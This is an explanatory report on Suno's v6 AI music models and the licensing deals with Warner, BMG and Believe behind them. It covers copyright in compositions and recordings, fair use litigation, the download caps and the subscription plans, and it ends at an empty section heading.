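# Suno v6: AI music models trained on licensed music

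## Suno, AI song generators and the rights in a song

Suno is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose AI models turn a written description into a finished song. On 9 September 2026 it released v6, a new family of models that it says it developed with industry partners including Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment were still suing Suno that day over the training of its earlier models, in a case that began in June 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Universal, Sony and Warner are the three largest record companies, known as the major labels.

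A user types a prompt and within seconds gets a complete song with vocals, instruments and lyrics. The prompt can name a genre, a tempo or a subject, or it can be looser. In the launch statement, *Introducing v6* (2026), Suno's co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman, suggested a song that "feels like midnight on a rooftop". Suno makes two versions each time, and the user picks one. Few users seem to have an audience in mind. Shulman said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, that 90 per cent of the people who use Suno on a given day create something, mostly for fun. In September 2025 users were generating about 7 million tracks and playing about 20 million minutes of music a day on the platform, according to the Indian newspaper The Statesman. That is less than three minutes of listening for each new track, or roughly one play, which fits Shulman's account.

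Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reported that by February 2026 more than 100 million people had used Suno, more than 2 million were paying for it, and its annual recurring revenue had passed 300 million dollars. The first number counts everyone who ever tried the service, so it is a poor measure of how many come back. Annual recurring revenue, which is the current rate of subscription income projected over a year, had been 50 million dollars at the start of 2025. An annual 300 million dollars from 2 million subscribers is about 12.50 dollars a month each, which is plausible because Suno then sold plans at 10 and 30 dollars a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*.

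Suno raised over 400 million dollars in June 2026 at a valuation of 5.4 billion dollars, as Shulman announced in *The Next Chapter for Suno* (2026). Its valuation seven months earlier was 2.45 billion. Newer user and revenue figures are scarce. Axios's report on the v6 launch and Contrary Research's company profile both still used the revenue figure from February. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures said in July that Suno had grown fourfold since her firm invested in autumn 2025, but *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) does not specify what that growth measures.

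A Suno help page lists the versions before v6, starting in autumn 2023 with v2, which could make at most 80 seconds of music at a time. Then came v3, v3.5, v4, v4.5 and v4.5+, followed by v5 in September 2025. The last version before v6 was v5.5, released on 26 March 2026, which let subscribers make songs in their own singing voice, as Shulman explained in *Suno v5.5* (2026). Suno said it would retire all of these versions when v6 arrived.

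### How a song generator works

Shulman outlined the process in the Sequoia Capital interview, which predates v6. If someone asks for a 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write lyrics about the road trip. Suno's software expands "1990s hip-hop" into a fuller set of cues about genre and style. The music model then produces sound from the lyrics and cues together.

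The last step is the hard one because sound takes up so much data. A digital recording is a list of numbers, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. Suno works with 48,000 measurements a second, so a three-minute song has about 8.6 million for a single audio channel. Shulman and his co-founders at first calculated that generating good music was out of reach by a couple of orders of magnitude, so they started a company to analyse audio instead. They turned to generating music after finding a way to compress audio very efficiently, which gives the model a much shorter sequence to process.

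Suno also decided to give the model no music theory. Shulman argues that a model built around the twelve tones of Western music could never produce a thirteenth, and that a model built around a fixed list of instruments could never produce a sound outside that list. Suno's models therefore treat a song as one sound wave, with no built-in division between the singer and the band.

Suno's model learns about music from recordings. It uses autoregression, a method that produces a sequence piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. In training, a model of this type receives a stretch of a recording and predicts what comes next. The training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next prediction more accurate. Over a very large number of recordings, the parameters come to reflect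 regularities such as how a drum pattern continues or how a voice sings a line of text. To make a new song, the model predicts each piece in the same way, starting from the lyrics and style cues, with no recording to check against. It chooses each piece partly at random, so one prompt can produce two different songs.

The main alternative is diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and refines a whole clip over repeated passes. Shulman said that Suno chose autoregression because it wanted full songs that tell a story, at a time when most systems made clips of 10 or 12 seconds. This choice resulted in poor sound, and he conceded that anyone could once recognise a Suno song from a single second of audio.

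In a further round of training, Suno uses data on users' preferences to steer the model towards songs that people like. Each request produces two versions, so Suno can record which one the user prefers. Shulman considers this data more valuable than model size, because his models are fairly small and music has no right answers against which to test a bigger one. However, he said that listeners may prefer one model's songs by 10 or 15 per cent in testing, and that this margin need not correlate with how much users like the model after its release.

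Developers have to train AI song generators on recordings, which requires copying them. Copying is one of the acts that copyright reserves to the owner, and recorded music usually has two owners.

### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song contains two separate works. The composition is the melody and any words, and its author is the songwriter. The sound recording is a particular performance, fixed in a file or on a disc, and its author is the performer, the producer or both. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, copyright in the recording is not a substitute for copyright in the composition.

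Dolly Parton, for example, wrote "I Will Always Love You", and the Copyright Office registered the words and music in 1973. Linda Ronstadt recorded it in 1975, Kenny Rogers in 1983 and Whitney Houston, most famously, in 1992. The Library of Congress's *Celebrating Women Through Their Copyright Story Dolly Parton and Whitney Houston* (2023) explains that Parton owns the composition in all of these versions but not Houston's recording. According to Mass Law Blog, the makers of *The Bodyguard*, which featured Houston's version, therefore needed two licences, one from Parton for the composition and one from Sony for the recording.

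A composition can be worth a lot to its owner even when someone else sings the hit version. Elvis Presley wanted to record Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You", but his manager asked for half of the publishing rights and Parton refused. She later joked that Whitney Houston's version had earned her enough to buy Graceland, Presley's house.

An AI company that wanted permission to train on Houston's recording would have to ask the same two owners as the film-makers did. A licence from the record company would not cover the composition unless that company also controlled it.

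### Who controls the rights

Songwriters and performers seldom manage these rights alone. The U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid* describes the usual arrangements in the United States. A songwriter typically assigns the copyright in a composition to a music publisher, which licenses it and passes on a share of the income. A performer signs with a record label, which commonly controls the licensing of the recording, whoever made it. Independent musicians who keep their own recordings often pay a distributor to deliver them to Spotify and similar services. The extent of a distributor's right to license those recordings depends on its contract with the musician.

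Collecting societies license certain uses of music for many rights holders at once, so a radio station doesn't have to negotiate with every songwriter whose work it plays. Most of the societies relevant to Suno represent songwriters and publishers.

| Rights holder | What it usually controls | Examples involved with Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Record label | Sound recordings | Warner (partner); Universal and Sony (suing) |
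| Distributor | Delivery of recordings that artists own | Believe, with its service TuneCore (partner) |
| Music publisher | Compositions | Round Hill Music (suing) |
| Collecting society | Certain uses of many members' compositions | GEMA in Germany, Koda in Denmark, SOCAN in Canada (all have brought claims) |

BMG, the remaining partner, is both a label and a publisher.

US law provides compulsory licences for some uses of music. Anyone who meets the legal conditions may use the work, and the owner cannot normally refuse. One such licence lets streaming services reproduce compositions. Another covers online radio, and the law gives 50 per cent of the royalties to the owner of the recording, 45 per cent to the featured artist and 5 per cent to backing singers and session musicians. No compulsory licence exists for training AI models, so a developer that wants permission has to negotiate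 for it. What a performer receives then depends on the deal and on the performer's own contract.

Copyright does not cover a singer's voice or name. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to the commercial use of their identity, and trademark law can protect a band's name. A singer could therefore bring a complaint over a generated song that resembles them, even if it copies no recording or melody. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company blocks prompts that directly ask for a known artist's likeness. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action on 1 September 2026 over the use of their names and likenesses. Suno says the claim has no merit.

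### Fair use

Suno did not have the major labels' permission when it trained its earlier models, and its defence in the United States is that it did not need any. Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The statute mentions purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and it gives judges four factors to weigh, which University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights* and SUNY Oneonta's *Fair Use* set out:

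1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial a part;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors case by case rather than simply counting them. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. In the resulting dispute, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that two factors favoured each side. He ruled against fair use because purpose and market effect both favoured Thomson Reuters, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. An appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026, and its judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw, according to Ritti and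 Whitford's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (2026).

Two California judges had ruled the other way in June 2025, in cases about books. William Alsup found Anthropic's training of its Claude models "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different use, and Vince Chhabria reached a similar view of Meta's Llama. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* notes that both judges said different economic evidence could have changed the result, and that both companies still faced possible liability for copying and storing pirated libraries.

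A song generator fits neither precedent neatly. Like Anthropic and Meta, Suno can point out that its models produce new works rather than reproduce old ones. But a chatbot has many uses that do not compete with a novel, whereas Suno uses songs to make more songs, which puts it closer to Ross on the fourth factor. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Which judge will decide fair use next in AI copyright litigation* (2025) includes the judge in Universal and Sony's Boston case among those who may have to decide. A developer does not need the fair use defence for works and uses that a licence covers. Suno obtained its first licence from a major label by settling with one of the three that had sued it.

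## Warner's settlement with Suno

Warner Music Group settled with Suno and became its partner on 25 November 2025, after seventeen months of suing it alongside Universal and Sony. Warner agreed to license its music to Suno, and Suno promised to replace its models and restrict downloads. Warner's companies left the lawsuit by voluntary dismissal in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*.

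Six days before the Suno deal, Warner settled with Udio, a rival song generator that the three major labels had also sued. That agreement covers both Warner's recordings and its music publishing business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025), so it includes both copyrights in a song. The scope of the Suno deal is less clear. In their joint press release, Warner Music Group (2025) and Suno promised new income for songwriters as well as artists, but they did not list the catalogues Suno may use or give an end date for the licence.

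Neither Warner nor Suno disclosed the financial terms of the settlement or of their continuing partnership, according to Hollywood Entertainment News' *AI-Music Heavyweight Suno Partners With Warner Music Group After Lawsuit Settlement*. AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc* lists any equity terms as undisclosed too, so outsiders cannot tell what Warner received for the past use of its recordings, or whether it received shares in Suno. Jack Brody of Suno again declined to discuss figures when Axios asked him at the launch of v6.

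### New models and the end of the old ones

The companies had promised "new, more advanced and licensed models" in 2026, and Suno released v6 that year. Suno says it trained v6 partly on licensed Warner music. The companies had also said that Suno would withdraw its existing models when the new ones launched. In October, *Suno Download Limits*, a guide by the competing music generator Mubert, reported that Suno had moved off every earlier model. By early November, *All Suno Plans & Pricing*, by the price tracker CostBench, listed only v6 models on Suno's three plans.

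Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* explains that users cannot generate new songs with a retired model, but songs already made with one stay in their libraries. Users can still play, share, remix, cover or extend those songs. Suno uses the new models for remixes, covers and extensions, so the results may sound different from the original.

A paying subscriber can also download an old song and use it commercially. The settlement therefore stopped the models Warner had sued over from making new songs, but left the songs they had already made in circulation. Users make millions of songs a day, so the number of songs still in circulation is very large.

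### The download caps

Until September 2026, paying subscribers could download as many songs as they liked. Under the settlement, free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them, and subscribers would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more. Suno published the figures on 10 August 2026 in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* and applied them from 3 September, six days before v6.

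| Plan | Price per month | Songs a user can generate | Downloads since 3 September 2026 | Commercial use of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | About 10 a day | Up to 7 in total | No |
| Pro | 8 to 10 dollars | About 500 a month | 20 a month | Yes |
| Premier | 24 to 30 dollars | About 2,000 a month | 60 a month, unlimited from Suno Studio | Yes |

The lower prices are for annual billing. A Pro subscriber who uses the whole plan can keep one song in 25, but many users throw away most of what they generate. CostBench, drawing on a small number of user comments, gives a range of 20 to 100 attempts for one satisfactory song. Pro's 2,500 monthly credits cover 250 attempts at 10 credits each, so someone who needs 20 attempts per song would finish about 12 songs a month and never reach the cap. The cap matters far more to people who are happy with the first result or who export songs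 in bulk.

Each song counts as one download in any file format, including its stems, which are separate files for parts such as the vocals and drums. Downloading the same song again doesn't use another download. Unused downloads expire each month, and the caps also apply to songs made before 3 September. Mubert gives the example of a Pro subscriber with 400 songs, who would need 20 months to download them all. Suno's FAQ includes a question from someone who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads, and the answer only explains how to cancel.

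Suno and Warner had announced that free users would get no downloads, but Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* pointed out that they got seven, for personal use only. Suno has since limited the seven downloads to accounts opened before 3 September, and newer free accounts get only occasional trial downloads, according to Mubert, which cited Suno's help centre in mid-October.

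Suno has kept its promise to sell extra downloads, although it was slow to give details. In October, Mubert could find no published price for them. By early November, CostBench listed them as available to buy.

The largest gap in the caps is Suno Studio, a production suite for Premier subscribers, where downloads remain unlimited. The joint press release did not mention this exemption, but Suno told its users about it at the time of the settlement in *A new chapter in music creation*. Suno says the exemption protects professional workflows and the caps make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". These aims conflict, because anyone willing to pay up to 30 dollars a month can get around the caps. How useful Studio is for bulk exports depends on how much work each song takes there.

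Suno's new terms also forbid users from recording songs from the site or ripping the audio stream. Universal and Sony accuse Suno of ripping streams from YouTube to collect training data. Suno may suspend or close the accounts of users who break the rule. Music Business Worldwide noted that Suno has not explained how it would detect such copying, but the terms allow it to put a fingerprint or watermark in each song to show which plan the song came from and whether the download was permitted. A streaming service or distributor that could read those marks could identify songs taken from Suno without a permitted download.

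The caps also mean that subscribers must use a download on a song before they can sell it or release it on a streaming service. According to Mubert's reading of the terms, the commercial rights are then permanent, even if the subscriber cancels. Suno does not allow commercial use of remixes of other users' songs on any plan.

### Artists' control and Songkick

Warner and Suno promised artists and songwriters "full control" over whether and how new AI-generated songs use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. This promise was largely untested by autumn 2026 because Suno had not yet launched the products that would use a consenting artist's voice or work. Brody called these products "phase two" of the partnerships, and Shulman said in the v6 announcement that they were still in development.

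The promise is also limited to what goes into a new song, and its list does not include sound recordings. The press release contains no similar commitment about training. A Warner singer could therefore refuse to let fans generate songs in her voice and still have no announced right to keep her recordings out of the training data, though her own contract with Warner may give her that right.

Suno also bought Songkick, a site for finding concerts, from Warner. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Suno, described the purchase as part of the same transaction. Malik (2025) reported in *Warner Music signs deal with AI music startup Suno, settles lawsuit* that the price was undisclosed. The companies said that Suno would keep Songkick running and that combining interactive music with live performance could bring artists and fans closer. They described no specific product, and Shulman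 did not mention Songkick when he launched v6.

### Why Warner settled

Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, said in the press release that Warner made the deal because Suno's user numbers and income were growing quickly, and he saw a chance to influence its models while they could bring in new revenue. He also said that an AI company is good for artists only if it commits to licensed models, makes payments that reflect the value of music "on and off platform", and lets artists and songwriters choose whether new AI songs use their identity or compositions.

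Axios obtained a note that Kyncl sent to staff after the v6 launch and reported on it in *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. In the note, he called licensing the "most effective lever" that Warner has to protect its artists and songwriters. He argued that v6 would let them earn money when people make music, as well as when people listen to it. He expects this income to grow as Spotify, Udio and the AI companies Klay and Stability introduce their own tools for remixing and interacting with songs.

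There is a good argument for his view. If Warner had stayed in the lawsuit, it might have won damages, but it might have won nothing if the court accepted Suno's fair use defence. By settling, it got Suno to agree to withdraw the disputed models and limit downloads. Suno did both within ten months, while Universal and Sony were still in court.

Warner had bargaining power because it had sued jointly with Universal and Sony, and it used that power to make its own deal. Axios concluded from the Suno and Udio settlements that labels have a lot of legal leverage over AI start-ups, especially when they act together. Kyncl told staff that litigation and legislation remain important alongside licensing, and in August 2026 Warner and Sony sued the AI company Anthropic.

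### Objections to the deal

Some rights groups fear that even licensed AI music will flood streaming services and make it harder for new human artists to find an audience, according to IBTimes UK's *Warner Music Drops Lawsuit Against Suno*. Some people have also generated songs in bulk, uploaded them to streaming services and collected royalties from artificial plays. In 2026 an artists' rights coalition called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory".

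Suno's answer to both complaints is the download cap, and SiliconANGLE (2025) interpreted the restrictions the same way when the companies announced them. The cap does more to address fraud than to limit the total amount of AI music. Someone who used to export thousands of songs a month from one account now has to open many accounts, buy extra downloads or work through Studio, all of which take money or time. But with 20 or more downloads each, Suno's 2 million subscribers could still download at least 40 million songs a month. Most will not use their full allowance, but the limit is far too high to prevent a flood by itself.

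Udio went further than Suno and switched off downloads completely after it settled with Universal in October 2025, so songs made there have to stay there. Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, argued publicly in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens", and Shulman had already assured users that downloads would remain. Both men addressed the interests of Suno's users but not the worries of musicians who have to compete with Suno's songs on Spotify. Kyncl's condition about the value of music "on and off platform" may be Warner's answer to those worries, since it suggests that Warner would rather be paid for songs that leave Suno than keep them inside. The financial terms are secret, so it is impossible to tell whether Warner earns anything from a download.

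The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* also objected that labels would get paid from the day v6 launched, while artists would have to wait for a product that did not yet exist. Kyncl's note partly contradicts this, because he told staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers. He did not say how large their share would be.

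IBTimes UK also mentioned a concern that AI-written lyrics could reproduce copyrighted words without consent. Suno has since begun screening the audio and lyrics that users upload. This should catch users who paste in someone else's lyrics, but it is a weaker safeguard against a language model that reproduces copyrighted lines on its own.

### Universal and Sony's attempt to see the agreement

Universal and Sony tried to get the details of the Warner deal through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. They asked for everything on Suno's plans to change its business after the deal, and for post-February 2025 records of its efforts to license training data.

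Universal and Sony's interest in the agreement comes from the fourth fair use factor, market effect. Suno maintains that a market for licensing music to train AI is not feasible. If so, the labels can hardly claim that unlicensed training cost them licence fees. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony must be allowed to see Warner's deal with Suno* reports their response that Suno had since signed exactly the type of agreement it had called unfeasible, and says they may have a good point. The two labels also had a commercial interest, because they had been negotiating their own licences with Suno and knowing Warner's price would have helped them.

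Paul Levenson, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, discussed the request with both sides on 12 March 2026 and refused it on 6 April. Universal and Sony objected two weeks later in UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Objection to the Magistrate Judge's April 6, 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026). The objection went to Judge Saylor, who presides over the case. Levenson's *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes* (2026) refers to review of rulings that are "clearly erroneous or contrary to law", which is a difficult standard to meet.

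Suno replied that the agreement was highly sensitive, had only "marginal relevance" to the labels' case and would probably be inadmissible, Music In Africa's *Suno opposes disclosure of Warner Music deal in AI copyright case* reported. Suno added that both sides had won and lost discovery disputes and that it had accepted its own defeats. One of those defeats came in the same April order, in which Levenson also refused to make the labels search the files of two top executives, Universal's Lucian Grainge and Sony's Rob Stringer, according to AI Law Wiki.

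Levenson's refusal is the latest known ruling on the Warner agreement. Universal and Sony can still cite the public announcement as a sign that Suno was able to buy a licence, but they have not obtained the document that would show what the licence cost.

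## The BMG and Believe licences

Almost nine months after the Warner settlement, Suno announced its next two large licences within four weeks of each other. The German music company BMG, which had never sued Suno, announced its deal on 12 August 2026. Believe, the French distributor that owns TuneCore, followed on 8 September, the day before v6 launched. It had spent the summer refusing to distribute songs made with Suno.

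### BMG

BMG belongs to the media group Bertelsmann and is the world's fourth-largest music company, according to MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal*. It represents more than 3 million songs and recordings, by artists including Tina Turner, Jelly Roll and Paul Simon. That number should grow, because BMG has agreed to merge with Concord, a rights holder with more than 125,000 artists and songwriters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. The companies did not say whether Suno's licence would cover Concord's catalogue.

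The agreement covers both BMG's recordings and its publishing catalogue, according to Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026). Where BMG controls the copyrights in both a recording and the underlying song, Suno can get all the permission it needs from one company.

It is harder to tell which uses of their music BMG's artists and songwriters have to agree to. BMG promised protection and payment to those "who choose to participate", and MusicRadar took this to mean that Suno gets only the participants' music. Suno's chief executive wrote more narrowly, in *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (Shulman, 2026), of "new economic opportunities for artists and songwriters that opt-in to them". Under that wording, a songwriter could turn down a future remix product and still have no say over training. Celine Joshua, who runs global marketing and streaming at BMG,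 called choice "the guiding principle" of the deal, which fits either reading. The answer may depend on each artist's contract with BMG, which determines what BMG can license without asking the artist.

The deal also settles Suno's earlier use of BMG's recordings and compositions for an undisclosed amount. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal* (2026) pointed out that BMG was not a plaintiff in the 2024 lawsuits, so the settlement pays for past use but does not end a lawsuit. BMG described the settlement as covering its catalogue in general and did not mention participation, so an artist who refuses to take part in future may still have lost any claim over past use that BMG controlled. It is unclear whether that artist gets a share of the money.

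Suno's payment to BMG for past use complicates its fair use defence in Boston, because Universal and Sony can now cite a second large music company that was willing to sell Suno a licence. The payment is not an admission that Suno broke the law, since companies often settle claims they think they could defeat.

In 2026, BMG sued Anthropic in California over lyrics by the Rolling Stones, Bruno Mars and others, alleging infringement of 493 copyrights (Brittain, 2026, *BMG Sues Anthropic for Using Bruno Mars, Rolling Stones Lyrics*). Neither BMG nor Suno has publicly explained why BMG treated Suno differently, but Suno had recently taken steps to protect lyrics. On 6 August it announced a set of safeguards, and the lyrics company Musixmatch said the same day that Suno was the first customer for Sentinel, its copyright detection system. Sentinel compares both prompts and finished songs with existing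 lyrics and compositions, so it could also catch a protected line that no user had typed in.

The timing may have helped BMG too. Twelve days before the announcement, a Munich court ruled against Suno in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA.

### Believe's block in April

Believe provides distribution, marketing and publishing services to independent artists and labels in more than 50 countries, and TuneCore is its service for musicians who release their own music. On 30 April 2026 both began automatically rejecting songs made wholly or partly on "pirate studios", Believe's term for AI generators, including Suno, that had trained on music without a licence. Believe announced licences with the AI companies Udio and ElevenLabs at the same time, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*.

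Denis Ladegaillerie, Believe's founder and chief executive, argued that songs from unlicensed models were illegal and that anyone who distributed them could be liable for infringement. He accused less careful distributors of building a "litigation time bomb". He also said that people used such songs for streaming fraud. His claim about fraud is better supported than his legal claim, because he assumed an answer to the fair use question, which the Boston court had yet to decide.

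Believe enforced the block with software that it said could identify the platform and model behind a song and was "99% reliable". That figure does not distinguish between missing an AI song and rejecting a human one. If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human recordings, Believe would reject 100 of every 10,000.

The block could stop only a minority of Suno songs from reaching streaming services. Music Business Worldwide cited a review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, which found that Suno accounted for more than 90 per cent of the most popular AI tracks and that DistroKid, a competitor of TuneCore, distributed over 75 per cent of them. A Suno user turned away by TuneCore could presumably go to DistroKid. Ladegaillerie wrote to the major streaming services asking them to use detection tools too. He admitted that TuneCore had "taken a bit of a hit" on forums for independent artists but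 said the block was right.

### The agreement in September

Under the new partnership, Suno's new models use music from participating Believe and TuneCore artists and labels, and songs made with those models become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore. Believe (2026) attributed the change to "the progress achieved in recent months for artists" but did not specify what had improved. Shulman (2026), in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, credited "many candid conversations" in which the companies found that they shared values.

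Ladegaillerie's comments in April offer a better explanation. He said he liked AI platforms that let users download their songs, as long as the platforms were properly licensed and paid artists fairly for training. He objected to the models Suno had already trained, which he thought would probably never be licensed. He was right about that, since Suno replaced them. By his standard, a new model trained with permission was acceptable, even without licences from Universal and Sony. The watermarks and download caps that Suno announced in August also partly addressed his worry about fraud.

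Believe also had commercial reasons. Some of Suno's paying subscribers want to release their songs and need a distributor, but the April block sent them elsewhere. Believe also expects a share of Suno's subscription income, according to Takuya Studio's *Le consentement d'abord chez Believe et TuneCore* (2026), a French bulletin summarising an interview Ladegaillerie gave on 16 September.

The April policy still applies to everything made with Suno's earlier models. Someone who made an album with v5 cannot release it through TuneCore, even with a paid plan and enough downloads. They could remake the songs in v6, since Suno now uses its new models for covers and remixes, but the announcement does not address whether Believe would accept the remakes. Its wording, "all tracks created by artists using Suno's new industry partner model", suggests it might.

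Users still need a paid plan and one of their monthly downloads to release a v6 song. Shulman said Suno's watermarking and fingerprinting would apply to music distributed through Believe and TuneCore.

Distributors have a financial reason to want those marks. Since April 2024 Spotify has charged them 10 euros a month for each track on which it detects flagrant artificial streaming. TuneCore passes the charge on to the account holder, repeats it for every month the track reappears in Spotify's report, and permanently removes the track from all services. These penalties come after the fake plays. TuneCore could use a watermark that survives editing to recognise a Suno song on arrival and watch it more closely, or reject it if it came from an old model.

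### Why each artist has to agree

TuneCore's customers mostly own their recordings, and an agreement to deliver a song to Spotify doesn't obviously include permission to train an AI model on it. Believe therefore could not license its whole catalogue to Suno as a label might, unless it relied on very broad contract terms.

Believe uses a double opt-in, which Ladegaillerie described in the September interview. An artist first ticks a box to have their music considered for any AI programme. Believe then offers each service separately, such as Suno, Spotify or YouTube, and the artist can refuse any of them. Suno does not train v6 on the recordings of artists who decline. Ladegaillerie said he accepted that this could mean fewer artists in the data.

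The first step resembles the existing AI & Data Protection Program, in which TuneCore offers to represent members in negotiations with AI companies. TuneCore also says it may sue companies that train on members' music without consent. The second step was in use again by October, when Believe and TuneCore artists could choose separately whether to opt into Spotify's AI tool for remixes and covers, as Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify's AI Remix Tool* (2026) reported. An artist can therefore let fans remix a song on Spotify while keeping it from Suno.

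Believe and Suno announced their deal without saying how many artists had agreed to it. When v6 launched, Axios reported only that Suno was now adding music from participating artists. The amount of music Suno has gained depends on how many artists take part, so Believe's size is a poor guide to it.

Individual consent also has some gaps. Believe's announcement refers to "artists and labels" choosing to take part, so if a singer is signed to a small label, the label may make the choice. A musician who recorded someone else's song can offer Suno the recording but not the composition. The companies also didn't explain what happens if an artist agrees and later changes their mind. Suno could leave the recordings out of its next model, but removing their influence from a model it has already trained is much harder.

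### The three deals compared

| | Warner | BMG | Believe and TuneCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 25 November 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| Rights covered | Warner's music, with no list of catalogues | Recordings and compositions | Music of participating artists and labels; compositions not mentioned |
| Who consents | Artists and songwriters, to the use of their identity and compositions in new songs | Artists and songwriters "who choose to participate"; unclear whether this includes training | Each artist or label, including for training |
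| Suno's past use | Settled, ending Warner's lawsuit | Settled without a lawsuit | Not mentioned |
| Distribution of Suno songs | Monthly download caps | No separate terms announced | v6 songs eligible; older songs still blocked |

Of the three deals, only Believe's has a publicly stated right for artists to stay out of the training data. Engadget inferred in *Warner Music drops lawsuit against AI music platform Suno* that artists would have to opt in to every part of Warner's deal, but Warner promised them a choice only about new songs.

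Believe probably made its licence opt-in and said nothing about Suno's past training because it doesn't own its customers' recordings. A distributor in that position cannot easily give up its customers' legal claims. TuneCore artists who think Suno trained its old models on their music may therefore still be free to sue, whether or not they license their music for v6.

### Objections from independent musicians

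Most of the organised opposition to Suno began before these two deals. In February 2026 the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, co-chair of the Artists Rights Alliance, told WBUR (2026) that the AI music economy rested on musicians' work, used without transparency or consent. She had helped organise the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign, which urged AI companies to seek licences. Suno now has licences from three companies, and Believe's artists can refuse to take part. Transparency has improved much less, because the prices and the number of participants remain private.

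Other groups want more than a licence. Gubitz, Lindvall and colleagues (2026) called on people to reject Suno outright in *Say No to Suno*, an open letter whose signatories include the heads of the Music Artist Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance. In June, a coalition of 29 organisations for artists, songwriters and managers addressed the music companies, demanding consent, fair pay and transparency in their AI deals, according to *Artists demand consent before the AI machine eats the songbook* (Indie Music Promotion, 2026). BMG promised choice and payment in its announcement two months later, but was vague about how much choice.

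Takuya Studio doubted that even Believe's opt-in gives musicians much protection, because it leaves the decision to huge numbers of self-releasing artists who have no lawyer and little time to read the terms. Ladegaillerie holds that the artist's consent comes first and that generative AI is only a marginal source of income and a marginal threat. In April he put AI-generated music at less than 0.5 per cent of all streams, although it made up 44 per cent of the tracks that the streaming service Deezer received each day. If he is right about the income, an artist who refuses gives up very little money.

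A TuneCore musician can keep her recordings out of v6, but she will still compete with other people's v6 songs, which TuneCore will deliver to the same services. By contrast, Unchained Music, a rival distributor, rejects songs made with Suno and has pledged not to allow AI training on its artists' catalogue.

Suno's support for independent artists has also drawn criticism. Shulman said the Believe partnership builds on Spark, a programme that gives emerging musicians funding, mentoring and marketing, and he promised to expand Spark with BMG. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) found that the fine print required participants to promote Suno and never criticise it, so their public comments are weak evidence of how well Suno treats independent artists.

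## What v6, v6-wild and v6-mini do

In May 2026 Suno offered six models, according to Contrary Research. Since 9 September it has offered three, all from the v6 generation. They differ in how predictable their songs are and who may use them.

The flagship model, v6, is available to Pro and Premier subscribers. Suno designed it to follow detailed instructions and produce polished songs in any genre. Those subscribers can also use v6-wild, which strays further from the prompt and mixes genres more freely, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*. v6-mini is faster and lighter, and is the only model of the three open to free accounts. All three can make up to eight minutes of music at a time.

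Suno's Jack Brody said in Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* that Suno offers paying customers the less reliable v6-wild because musicians often don't want the model's single best song. They are "looking for a brainstorming partner". Roo Knows, a newsletter whose publisher sells Suno prompts, also attributes a technical reason to Brody. A model that Suno steers too closely towards users' average preferences drifts towards pop whatever the prompt. Suno therefore tuned v6-wild less tightly to that average, which should produce more surprises but also more failures.

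The plans were as follows when CostBench checked them on 5 November 2026.

| | Free | Pro | Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | None | 10 dollars, or 8 with annual billing | 30 dollars, or 24 with annual billing |
| Models | v6-mini | All three | All three |
| Credits | 50 a day | 2,500 a month | 10,000 a month |
| Songs in production at once | 4, in a shared queue | 10, with priority | 10, with priority |
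| Longest audio upload | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Stem separation | None | 2 types | 3 types |
| Custom models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suno Studio | No | No | Yes |

Suno did not raise its prices for v6. Its plan page, *Start making music for free*, listed the same prices in June, when free users had a version of v4.5 and subscribers had v5.5. Suno had added no newer model by early November.

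### Making and changing a song

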